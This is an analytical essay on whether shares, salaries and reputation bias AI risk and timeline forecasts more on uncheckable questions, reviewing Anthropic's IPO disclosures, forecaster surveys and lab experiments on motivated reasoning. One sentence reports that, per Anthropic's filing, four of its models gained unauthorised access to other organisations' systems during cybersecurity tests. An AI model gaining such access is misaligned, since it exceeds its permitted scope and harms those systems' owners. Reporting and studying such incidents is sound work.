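# Do financial and career stakes shape AI risk estimates most on questions that cannot be checked?

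## The claim and what a test of it requires

Estimates of how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is vary widely, even among specialists. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Other specialists put theirs close to zero or think nobody can sensibly name one. Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, called timelines, also vary.

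One explanation for the spread in AI risk estimates is that money and careers bias judgment. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey of 4,260 researchers, advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that AI developers have a conflict of interest that any ethics panel would flag. A stake here is whatever a person stands to gain or lose (shares, salary, funding, reputation) if other people believe a given answer or if it turns out to be true. An insider works for, or owns shares in, a company that develops advanced AI. An outsider judges AI without that tie but may have other stakes.

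A more specific version of the suspicion is that stakes should affect forecasts most on questions that no result will settle. Someone whose forecast will be checked next year has a reason to be careful, whatever they would like to be true, and that reason disappears when no check is coming. This version combines two claims. The gap claim is that insiders and outsiders differ more on questions nobody can check than on questions somebody can. The stake claim is that stakes cause the extra difference. Anyone with enough survey answers can test the gap claim by comparing them, but testing the stake claim takes much more, because the gap could exist even if nobody's judgment were biased.

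### Hard questions and uncheckable questions

A question is checkable if an agreed observation will settle it within a few years, and uncheckable if nothing will settle it in time to reward or embarrass the people who answered. Checkability doesn't have much to do with difficulty. In 2022 it was hard to predict whether an AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but anyone could verify the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* recounts that AI systems reached that level in July 2025, which most forecasters had not expected. Whether humanity will be extinct by 2100 is both hard to predict and uncheckable.

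A test of the claim has to separate how hard a question is from whether its answer can be checked. Suppose a researcher compares forecasts of next year's chip sales with forecasts of extinction and finds a wider gap on extinction. That may show only that people disagree more about harder questions. It is more useful to compare extinction with something like the olympiad question, which is also hard but can be checked.

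Extinction forecasts are also unusually hard to check. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check them, and survival to 2101 would barely distinguish a low forecast from a higher one. A person who said 1% gave survival a probability of 99%, and a person who said 10% gave it 90%, so survival favours the lower forecast by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A single coin toss that lands heads is stronger evidence, since it favours a two-headed coin over a fair one by a factor of 2.

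Whether a timeline forecast can be checked depends on its date and wording. A forecast that AI will do a particular job by 2028 is checkable, unlike the same forecast for 2060. A forecast of "human-level AI" is hard to check because no observation would convince everyone that it had arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in its 2022 tournament by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) exists. That can be checked, but the result depends on one person's opinion.

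People with stakes already argue about which questions are uncheckable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, wrote a book on the subject without the evidence its title led readers to expect. The charge of unfalsifiability has some force, but if nothing observed before the event could count against a forecast of doom, nothing could count against a forecast of safety either. Whether a forecast can be checked also depends on which rival forecast it is compared with. Someone who expects powerful AI and then disaster makes a prediction that can be tested against the view that powerful AI is impossible this century, but hardly any that can be tested against the view that powerful AI will arrive and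 turn out well.

### Who gains from which answer

Anthropic's employees are the clearest current example of a financial stake. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, valued employees' options and other equity at close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offer price. The company had about 5,300 employees. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, projected their average worth at more than that amount.

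It is less clear what a person with that much at stake should want others to believe about AI risk. Yampolskiy expects developers to play the danger down, because fear of AI threatens their freedom to build it. Anthropic's share filing offers some support for this view. The company told investors that a serious incident involving anyone's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. It also warned that its public positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. If so, shareholders have a financial reason to call AI safe.

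Yet Ortutay also observes that AI's enormous risk, together with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Warnings that AI could end the world imply that it is powerful, and they may make the company that issues them look more trustworthy, which is why some critics dismiss them as marketing. So the same shares can push a holder's p(doom) up or down. Their effect on timelines is easier to predict, because a company that needs money for computers now does better if investors think the payoff is near. An insider with short timelines therefore fits the stake claim whether their p(doom) is high or low. To test the claim, researchers have to specify beforehand which way the stake should push p(doom).

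The two kinds of forecast also differ in how the forecaster can gain from them. A shareholder profits if powerful AI arrives early, whether or not anybody believed in it beforehand, but no one's shares pay out if humanity goes extinct. A p(doom) estimate can therefore benefit a forecaster financially only through what other people think of it, though the forecaster may also take some comfort in believing that their own work is harmless.

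Outsiders have their own reasons to prefer one answer. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such disasters, depend on grants and jobs that would be hard to justify if the danger turned out to be negligible, and that pushes their estimates up. The sums are small compared with an early employee's shares, and someone who mainly wanted to be rich would not have chosen the field, but a modest salary can be a large stake for someone whose skills few other employers want. Some of their funding also depends on the AI companies. The Next Web, reporting on the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, noted that safety funding comes from the same handful of AI companies, whether through founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets. A safety researcher on such a grant could lose it if AI share prices collapsed.

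An academic who has argued for twenty years that present methods will never produce general intelligence has a reputation to protect, which pushes their estimates towards long timelines and, usually, low risk. Disclosing shareholdings would not reveal this influence.

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or so. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* treats them and domain experts, who specialize in the field a question concerns, as two groups with different claims to know the future. A superforecaster's reputation depends on calibration, meaning that about one in ten of the things they call 10% likely should happen. Most dramatic things do not happen over short periods, so staying near the historical rate tends to score well. A high p(doom) would look like a departure from that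 habit, and the forecaster would never receive a score that vindicated it. This reputational stake probably pushes their estimates down, though it is weaker and more speculative than the stake that comes from owning shares.

Published comparisons tend to cover only insiders' stakes. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, marks people who build or fund AI systems. Its compilers add that the mark records a professional constraint and does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. That is fair, but sceptical professors and grant-funded safety researchers, who also have stakes, get no mark. If a comparison treats outsiders as neutral, it attributes every gap between the two groups' estimates to insiders' stakes, including gaps that outsiders' stakes created.

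### How large is a gap?

The gap claim is about the difference in gaps, which is how much two groups disagree on uncheckable questions compared with how much they disagree on checkable ones. The result of this comparison can depend on the unit used to measure disagreement, as a pair of invented questions shows.

| Invented question | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
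| Checkable | 20% | 10% | 10 | 2.25 |
| Uncheckable | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 | about 10 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% is odds of 0.25 and 10% is odds of 0.111. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25 for the checkable question, compared with about 10 for the uncheckable one. The gap claim fails by a wide margin if disagreement is measured in percentage points, because the groups then disagree eleven times as much about the checkable question. It holds if disagreement is measured in odds ratios, since the ratio for the uncheckable question is more than four times as large (10 divided by 2.25).

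Both units are reasonable. Odds ratios match the way evidence works in probability theory, where it multiplies a person's odds. To agree with Group A, Group B would need evidence ten times more likely if the event is coming than if it is not. Percentage points are more useful for decisions, because the expected loss from a disaster rises in proportion to its probability. For risks below a few per cent, odds ratios are the better choice, because even large relative differences amount to only a few points. But few people have a settled sense of the difference between 1% and 0.1%, and a respondent who types one instead of the other can change the ratio tenfold.

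A test also has to consider the direction of the disagreement, because the gap claim is only about its size and a stake should push estimates either up or down. If insiders' stake should have raised their risk estimates, but they gave lower estimates than outsiders on uncheckable questions, a large difference in gaps would be evidence against the stake claim.

### Explanations that need no bias

Insiders' risk estimates may differ from outsiders' simply because insiders know more. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that, according to Anthropic's share filing, four of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff can learn of such things before the public does and revise their estimates. If private information of this sort explains the gap, it should help insiders on checkable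 questions too, and the gap should narrow once the facts are public. However, O'Donovan and colleagues draw on earlier sociology of technology to argue that the people nearest a technology are the most uncertain about it, while those one step removed are more easily enchanted.

Selection is harder to rule out. It occurs when people take a job, or answer a survey, because of views they already hold. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to join a company trying to build it, and someone who thinks the danger is trivial will not take up safety research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 42% of its participants agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The safety researchers among them showed a different pattern of answers from the academics and engineers. Stakes and selection would both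 produce this difference, and the survey cannot separate them because the participants had already chosen their careers. Selection can also affect the comparison group. A gifted forecaster who came to believe in a high p(doom) might have left general forecasting for safety work, which would lower the average among those who stayed. Selection can also affect who replies to a survey. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 published researchers, of whom 5,318 finished the questionnaire, and the team assumes that those willing to respond differ somewhat from the rest.

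People may also be answering different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Asked for the probability of a star, you might go by the sides you have seen and say 1/3. Asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you might count only the star you know of and say 1/6. Asked whether a star could come up, you might allow that every hidden side has one and say 4/6. People who have seen the same sides could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of four. With an ordinary die, no sides would be hidden and the answers would match. Differing interpretations will therefore tend to spread answers most where people know least, which is also where questions tend to be uncheckable. "Doom" can mean extinction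 or a permanent loss of human control, by 2100 or at any time, and the p(doom) chart comes with a warning that its figures mix such definitions and dates.

The remaining rival explanation is that people start from different priors, meaning what they believe before seeing the evidence. Suppose two groups are estimating how often some event occurs, and each starts from a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Its two parameters act like counts of imagined hits and misses, and its mean is the hits divided by the total. The low group starts at Beta(1,9) and expects a rate of 10%, while the high group starts at Beta(5,5) and expects 50%.

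If both groups then watch the same 90 trials, of which 30 are hits, each adds the 30 hits to its first number and the 60 misses to its second. The low group now has Beta(31,69), with a mean of 31%, and the high group has Beta(35,65), with a mean of 35%. The gap between the means shrinks from 40 points to 4. After *n* shared trials the gap is 4/(10 + *n*), however many were hits. If the groups never share any trials, it stays at 40 points.

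If the question with 90 trials counts as checkable and the one with none as uncheckable, the gap between estimates is 36 points larger on the uncheckable question. The odds ratio between the estimates is 9 on that question and about 1.2 on the checkable one. The gap claim is strongly true in this example, even though nobody in it has any stake or has reasoned badly. Wide disagreement about extinction is therefore poor evidence of bias on its own, because humanity has no run of 90 comparable episodes to learn from.

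The example is simpler than real life in one way, because the two groups agree on what counts as a hit. When an AI model misbehaves in a laboratory test, one researcher may see it as a step towards disaster and another as a safety check that worked, so more evidence might not bring their views closer together.

The same arithmetic can show how a stake might affect estimates. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Suppose two people start with the same prior, Beta(5,5), but one of them dislikes hits and counts only half of them. After the 90 trials, the fair-minded person's estimate is 35%, while the motivated person has counted 15 hits and 60 misses and is at about 24%. With no trials, both are at 50%. This kind of bias acts on evidence, so it separates the estimates only when there are data, which is the reverse of what the stake claim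 predicts. For stakes to matter most on uncheckable questions, they have to affect the prior, or vague evidence has to be much easier to discount than a clear result.

### Belief and statement

People may publicly give the estimate that is useful to them rather than the one they believe, although the discussion so far has assumed that they say what they think. Suppose one person sincerely but mistakenly puts the risk at 5% because their shares have biased their judgment. Another has sound judgment and privately thinks the risk is 20%, but has a reason to conceal this and says 5%. A table of public estimates would list the same low number for both.

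In Anthropic's filing, belief and statement are hard to separate. The company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan sets this beside Amodei's personal estimate of 10% to 25%. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, which suggests candour. But Mowshowitz (2026), who went through the document closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down to sound as normal as possible. These descriptions can both be accurate, because companies that sell shares have to disclose what could go wrong but also want people to buy the shares. A text written under those two pressures is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes.

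Anonymity removes much of the reason to speak strategically, but it does not remove motivated reasoning. If insiders gave the same estimates anonymously as they do in public, strategy would be an unlikely explanation for their gap with outsiders. If anonymity closed the gap, their stakes would be affecting what they say publicly, and their private judgment might be sound.

### What an ideal test would measure

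The ideal experiment would assign stakes at random. Researchers would first record everyone's estimates, so that they did not mistake existing views for effects of the stake. They would then give half the participants shares whose value depended on how the world came to regard AI. Everyone would read the same briefing, to control for private information, and answer questions with defined terms and dates. The researchers would state in advance whether they expected the shares to raise or lower each estimate.

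The experimenters would also vary checkability by itself. The neatest way is to ask everyone the same question, but tell some participants that a panel will score and publish their answers next year and tell the others that nobody ever will. Difficulty, wording and background evidence are then identical. If the stake claim is right, the shares will shift estimates in both conditions, and shift them further when answers won't be scored. Each participant would answer once in private and once under their own name.

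No one will give people $40 million at random, so real studies can use only parts of this design, with either small stakes in a laboratory or large stakes that people chose for themselves. The full design still shows how bias can be measured where the truth is unknown. No one can say how far a given p(doom) is from the correct figure, but researchers could see whether a person's figure moves when they receive the shares, and whether it moves further when no one will ever check it.

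## Laboratory experiments on wishful judgment and vague evidence

Laboratory researchers can randomly assign who gains from which answer, which nobody can do with a stake of $40 million. The gain may be only a few pounds, but random assignment rules out selection and private information as explanations for differences in people's answers. These experiments support part of the stake claim. People often lean towards the answer that suits them, and in some tasks they lean further when the evidence is vague. There is much less evidence that they lean further when they won't be told the correct answer, and most of it comes from one experiment with 200 students.

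### How a wish gets into a judgment

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people cannot believe whatever they like. Someone who wants a conclusion tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and gives up the conclusion if the case fails. The wish affects what the person looks for and remembers while building that case. Students who want to believe they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and may work out a theory of why people with their personality do well. They feel objective because they have reasons, and they don't notice that they would have thought of different reasons if they had wanted a different conclusion.

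People can also want to be right, whatever the answer is. In experiments that Kunda reviews, participants who expected to justify their judgments to others thought harder and relied less on first impressions. But in studies by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, having to justify a judgment reduced bias only if people knew about it before they saw the evidence. So scoring AI forecasts may do little to reduce bias in people who did most of their reading before anyone proposed scoring them.

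Kunda's theory implies that wishes should affect judgment most where evidence is vague, because vague evidence can support more than one defensible conclusion. But vague evidence doesn't make a question uncheckable, since the question may be settled next year. Extinction forecasts rest on vague evidence and also can't be checked, so an experiment has to separate the two to show which one allows bias.

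David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg (1989), in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation*, found that students flattered themselves more on vague traits than on precise ones. Punctuality has a fairly clear standard, but people can define sophistication to fit the qualities they have. Some of that flattery may not be an error, since each student could be right by their own definition. The psychologist Christopher Hsee called a related effect "elastic justification", in which a tempting but irrelevant consideration sways people more when the relevant one is vague.

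Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, assigned participants to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Everyone read the same case file and predicted what a judge would award, and the plaintiffs predicted higher awards than the defendants did. The gap was smaller among people who learned their role only after reading the file, which fits Kunda's view that wishes bias people's judgment as they take in the evidence. A judge had assessed the case, so the predictions could be checked. A stake can therefore bias judgment even on a checkable question, at least when the file contains enough evidence to support both sides.

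Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) found that debaters at competitions where the organisers assign sides by lot also came to believe more in the side they had drawn. Their stake resembles an AI company employee's more than it may seem to, because believing a message is useful to someone who has to persuade others of it all week.

### Blurring the evidence by degrees

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, used evidence that they could make clearer or vaguer. Participants saw a pattern on a screen and said which of two types it was. If it was one of the types, they faced a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within the next eight seconds. Their answers could not affect this risk, and correct answers earned a bonus, so it made sense to report the pattern as accurately as possible.

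The team kept switching which pattern meant danger, so that a general tendency to see one pattern could not distort the result. They measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones, and found it in all four main experiments.

| Task | Participants | Threat | Bonus for accuracy (low or high) | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted pattern, in a laboratory | 60 | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
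| One tilted pattern, online | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| Eight tilted patterns in a row | 426 | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
| Counting coloured dots | 407 | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |

On average, participants identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. Vagueness increased this wishful thinking in every experiment. In the shock experiment, the bias was about 2.4 points for the easiest patterns and about 8 points for the hardest.

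Before looking at these results, it helps to know what the team's model had predicted. In the model, a person picks a belief by weighing the comfort of feeling safe against the cost of being wrong. The resulting amount of wishful thinking, *W*, is

*W* = 2*σqZ* / (*M* + 2*λ*)

Here *σ* is how prone the person is to anxiety, *q* is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, *Z* is how bad the shock would be, *M* is the bonus for accuracy, and *λ* is how hard it is to fool oneself, which increases as the pattern gets clearer. Wishful thinking should therefore fall when the pattern is clearer or the bonus is larger, and rise when the shock would be worse.

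The results supported only the prediction about clarity. Raising the bonus from £0.10 to £8 in the second experiment left wishful thinking at about 17 points. Participants noticed the money, since they took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder. They also felt more anxious about losing £5 than £0.10, but wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

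The bonus reduced wishful thinking only when effort could produce better evidence. In the dot experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. The higher bonus reduced wishful thinking among the 38% who said they sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias, while those who never counted were right 73% of the time and the higher bonus did not reduce their bias. Engelmann and colleagues therefore proposed a revised model in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, but not beyond it. This is very close to Kunda's idea that people believe what they want within the limits of reason.

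Participants judged wishfully even though they could soon be proved wrong, which fits poorly with the claim that stakes shape estimates most on questions that cannot be checked. They waited no more than eight seconds to find out whether a shock or loss was coming, and if it came, it proved that the dangerous pattern had been on the screen. This check was only partial, however, because two out of three dangerous patterns brought no shock or loss, so participants got no proof of what they had seen.

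Vagueness did not have the same effect when the evidence came as a written message. Keating and Fan (2024), in *Ambiguity Undermines Persuasive Effectiveness*, tested what they call the ambiguity principle, that people whose identity is tied to a belief will resist an unwelcome message less if its evidence is unambiguous. In their first experiment, 112 undergraduates read a notice about drinking among their fellow students that appeared to come from the state health department. One version used phrases such as "scientists agree", and the other used phrases such as "most researchers believe" and mentioned a lack of expert consensus. The second experiment tested messages about COVID-19 prevention and gun laws on adults across the United States. Overall, the results did not support the principle, and ambiguous messages were simply less persuasive.

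This doesn't contradict the pattern experiments outright. Keating and Fan measured rather than assigned how much each person's identity was involved, and 112 students in two groups are too few to show reliably whether one modest influence depends on another. Ambiguity also meant something different in their notices: fewer experts accepted the claim, which should lead even a reader with no stake to give it less weight. But arguments about AI risk reach most people as statements about what experts think, which resemble these notices much more than they resemble a tilted pattern flashed for a fraction of a second. The link between vagueness and bias is solid for perception but much less certain for arguments.

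### Telling people whether they will learn the truth

In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Drobner (2020) gave everyone equally vague evidence and varied only whether they expected to learn the truth. This is the closest any experiment comes to testing the claim that bias is worst on questions that cannot be checked.

The idea came from conflicting results in earlier research. Psychologists and neuroscientists had asked people to estimate the chance of future events in their own lives, such as getting a particular disease, and then told them the average rate. Drobner lists 15 such studies, 14 of which found that people gave good news more weight than bad. Economists had mostly asked people how they ranked on a test they had just taken, and their eight studies had mixed results. Drobner noticed that nobody in the psychologists' studies could expect to learn the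 answer before going home, whereas people in the economists' studies might well have expected to. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two fields differ in many other ways and, as Engelmann and colleagues note, critics have argued that unbiased updating could produce the psychologists' results.

For the new experiment, 200 students in Munich solved 15 puzzles like those in an IQ test, and a computer put them in groups of four. Each student stated how likely they were to have come first, second, third or last in their group. Drobner then told half of them that they would learn their true rank by the end of the session, and the other half that they would not. Next, each student found out whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group, and stated the four probabilities again. Throughout, honest answers gave students the best chance of winning a €2 prize.

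The stake here was pride. Drobner did not assign it, since nearly everyone would like to be clever, but assigned the check instead.

To test whether students responded fairly to the news, Drobner compared their responses with those prescribed by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A student who thinks all four ranks equally likely expects an average rank of 2.5. The top student in a group always beats another randomly chosen member, the second does so two times in three, the third one time in three, and the last never. After a win, the four probabilities should become 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, which gives an expected rank of 1.67. The student should therefore move up by 0.83 of a rank after a win and down by the same amount after a loss.

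Drobner then plotted how far students' beliefs moved against how far they should have moved under Bayes' rule. A slope of 1 means that people respond in full proportion to the strength of the news. The table gives the slopes and the shift that the fitted lines imply for the student who began by considering all ranks equally likely.

| Condition and news | Slope | Implied shift, in ranks | Shift under Bayes' rule |
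|---|---|---|---|
| Truth withheld, good news | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Truth withheld, bad news | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Truth due, good news | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Truth due, bad news | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Students who expected to learn their rank treated good and bad news alike. Those who didn't expect to learn it followed good news fairly closely but hardly distinguished between mildly and severely bad news. The slope of 0.08 makes this effect look larger than it was, because these students did lower their opinion of themselves after bad news, by about 0.38 of a rank in the example. Their error was to lower it by nearly the same amount however bad the news was. Across the whole group, the average belief ended up only 0.05 of a rank rosier than Bayes' rule implied, too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

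Students could also protect their pride by changing how much they thought the IQ test mattered. Drobner asked them how important it was for success in studies and at work. When students were not going to learn how they had really done, those who happened to have received good news had about 2.7 times the odds of giving a higher rating for studies, and about 3.2 times for work. When they were going to learn, the news made no clear difference. A forecaster could similarly accept an embarrassing result but decide that the question was never very important. But the students lost nothing by exaggerating the test's importance, and Drobner cautions that people may behave differently when they do.

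Within the group that would not learn the truth, the gap between the slopes for good and bad news is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004, meaning that so large a gap would arise about four times in a thousand if there were no real one). The other group shows no such gap. But a clear result in one group and an unclear result in the other do not establish that the groups differ, so they do not show that the check made the difference. Drobner's direct comparison of the groups' slopes for bad news gives p = 0.067, which is suggestive at best. Drobner also randomly assigned the condition to ten whole sessions of 20 students, not to 200 students individually, so anything unusual about a session could have affected everyone in it.

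Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reran the analysis and reproduced every result. They then looked for students who had missed the logic of the task. A student who has lost to a member of their group cannot be first, and one who has won cannot be last, but 87 of the 200 students gave the impossible rank some probability. Without those 87, the slope for bad news among students who would not learn the truth rises from 0.08 to 0.44, and the difference between good and bad news halves and is no longer statistically significant.

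Confusion may not have produced the whole effect. Wishful thinking could also lead students to cling to first place after losing, so dropping those students might remove what Drobner set out to measure. Going by Batmanov and Grigoryeva's sample sizes, among students who would not learn the truth, 25 of the 50 who got bad news held on to an impossible rank, compared with 16 of the 50 who got good news. Among those who would learn it, the numbers were 23 and 23. We would expect this pattern if some of the mistakes were motivated, but a difference of nine students is weak evidence. Batmanov and Grigoryeva say that they have not invalidated the result, and that the smaller sample explains some of the loss of significance. Drobner's effect is plausible, but it needs to be tested in a much larger experiment.

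Drobner tested only the extremes, where participants learned the answer either within the hour or never. Most forecasts that count as checkable fall in between. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2025) gave participants noisy feedback on a similar test and revealed their true rank four weeks later. Participants gave bad news less weight than good news, even though they would eventually learn their rank.

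If a four-week wait is enough to let the bias back in, the line between checkable and uncheckable AI questions may be in the wrong place. Forecasts for 2028 and 2100 both look far beyond four weeks, so pride could bias them equally. The bias would then raise disagreement on both kinds of question without changing the difference between them. However, public forecasters have to live with their results in front of colleagues and rivals, unlike participants who learn a test rank and leave. None of these experiments tested whether such exposure restrains people over years.

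### Experiments in which money made no difference

Experiments with money are more relevant to the effect of owning shares than experiments on pride, and several of them found no wishful judgment. Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, asked 222 people in London and Berlin to guess which of two urns a computer was drawing from. Urn A held five blue balls and three red, and urn B the reverse. Participants knew the starting odds and saw five draws, stating a probability after each one. Those randomly assigned to some groups received £10 if the urn was A and £0.10 if it was B. Those in the comparison group received £0.10 in either case.

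Each blue ball should multiply the odds on urn A by 5/3, and each red ball should divide them by 5/3, whichever urn a participant hopes for. Barron found no sign that participants who stood to win £10 if the urn was A responded more to blue balls than to red ones, as wishful thinkers would. On average, participants came close to following Bayes' rule. Individuals varied a good deal, but there was no sizeable group of optimists among them.

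Participants also earned money for accurate probabilities, so a cautious person with £10 on urn A could use that payment as insurance by giving urn A a lower probability than they believed. This hedging might have masked wishful thinking, so Barron measured how each participant distorted their answers about events with known odds and corrected their other answers accordingly, but the asymmetry still didn't appear.

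In *Good news and bad news are still news* (2019), Coutts compared how people update beliefs about themselves, about money, and about matters in which they have no stake. People updated no differently on questions that could bring good or bad news than on neutral ones. The neutral questions show how people handle evidence when they don't prefer any answer, which helps experimenters avoid mistaking a general quirk of reasoning for wishful thinking. According to Drobner, Coutts was the only one of the eight economists to tell participants explicitly that they would learn the truth by the end.

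Both results are consistent with the stake claim, since both experiments gave people evidence of known strength and an answer the same day. Kunda's theory would also predict little bias when a blue ball can be interpreted in only one way. But the results fit equally well with the simpler view that a chance of winning money doesn't bias belief. Neither experiment combined vague evidence with a withheld answer, so they can't distinguish between the two views.

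A fifth experiment by Engelmann and colleagues suggests that wishful thinking depends on whether payments are described as losses or gains. In the tilted-pattern task, 600 people were offered the same payments, described in two ways. Half began with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever the bad pattern appeared, while the other half began with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the good pattern appeared. The first group showed about 14 points of wishful thinking, while the second leaned about 5 points towards pessimism, perhaps because some of them were hedging. The team argues that losses cause anxiety and that people deceive themselves to relieve it. Barron's participants had little to be anxious about because they could only win.

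At AI companies, forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and forecasts of catastrophe involve different feelings. An employee who hopes that powerful AI will arrive soon anticipates a gain, and in these experiments gains produced little or no optimism. Catastrophe is a loss, so the wish to feel safe should lower estimates of it. But everyone would lose from extinction, so this wish could lower the estimates of insiders and outsiders alike and leave no gap between them. Insiders do have an extra reason for anxiety if they think their own work might contribute to the disaster, and employees who already count their shares as wealth may feel a fall in the share price as a loss.

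### Paying people to be accurate

Political questions are also useful for studying motivated answers, because people have strong loyalties and researchers know the facts. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) separates the effect of these loyalties from honest differences in belief. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime and climate change, giving for each a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number, and had to judge whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied.

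An unbiased person learns nothing about the source from such a message. They have just said that "higher" and "lower" are equally likely, so a truthful source and a lying source were equally likely to send either one. Yet participants thought that messages favourable to their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same result. Different priors cannot explain it, because each message was built around the person's own prior. Since the messages carried no usable information, this is motivated reasoning about evidence that is as vague as possible, although the underlying questions had known answers.

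Paying people for correct answers can show how much of a partisan answer they sincerely believe. John Bullock and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, and Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, offered survey respondents money for correct answers to factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree. In both studies, the money narrowed the gap between the parties. It gave respondents no new facts, so some must have already had a less partisan answer but preferred to give one that favored their side. Others may have thought harder or guessed what the researchers would count as correct, so the narrowing is not a precise measure of insincerity.

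Payment reduced the biases much less in the pattern experiments, where higher bonuses increased effort but reduced wishful thinking only when the effort produced better evidence. Engelmann and colleagues also report that Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele found no effect of accuracy payments on the debaters' self-persuasion. Together, these results suggest that payment removes answers people don't really believe but doesn't correct most of their sincere errors.

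Comparisons of AI forecasts can mislead because the gap between insiders and outsiders could be wider on extinction than on short-run questions, even if their private judgments differed by the same amount on both. Forecasters in a tournament that scores short-run questions lose points if loyalty makes their answers less accurate. Nobody can pay them for a correct answer about extinction, so they give up no reward by answering out of loyalty.

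### From small payments to large fortunes

The experiments give little reason to think that a $40 million stake would distort judgment far more than a £5 stake, which can shift it by several points. Raising the possible loss fifty-fold from ten pence barely increased wishful thinking in the pattern task, and a £10 stake had no effect in Barron's experiment. If people deceive themselves only as far as the evidence allows, as Engelmann and colleagues propose, a modest stake may already bring them to that limit. Bias in AI forecasts would then depend mainly on how much room the evidence leaves for interpretation, and on extinction it leaves a great deal. However, no laboratory has tested a stake that would change a participant's life, and a fifty-fold increase from ten pence is a poor guide to the effect of one.

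Expertise could reduce wishful judgment or make it worse. The participants who counted dots had less room to fool themselves, and the same is probably true of professionals who can run tests on an AI model to see what it can do today. They have no comparable test for what AI will do to humanity by 2100. Kunda's theory also implies a disadvantage for experts, who can use their greater knowledge to build a better case for whatever they want to believe.

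Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, while a career lasts decades, and this is a bigger difference than the one in expertise. In a study by the economist Florian Zimmermann, which Drobner reviews, participants responded even-handedly at first to feedback about their ability but became optimistic later, as they found ways to suppress the negative part. Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2024) followed people for four weeks as they worked through a tedious task of unknown length. Workers given more scope for motivated reasoning grew too optimistic about how much was left and put off more of it. The researchers traced this error to selective memory. A one-hour experiment would not show an employee slowly forgetting the worrying test results and remembering the reassuring ones.

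Individuals also differed in the pattern experiments. Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but others showed the reverse, and a person's level in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their level in the other half. A company could therefore be more biased than a random group of students holding the same shares if it happened to attract optimists, or less biased if it attracted worriers.

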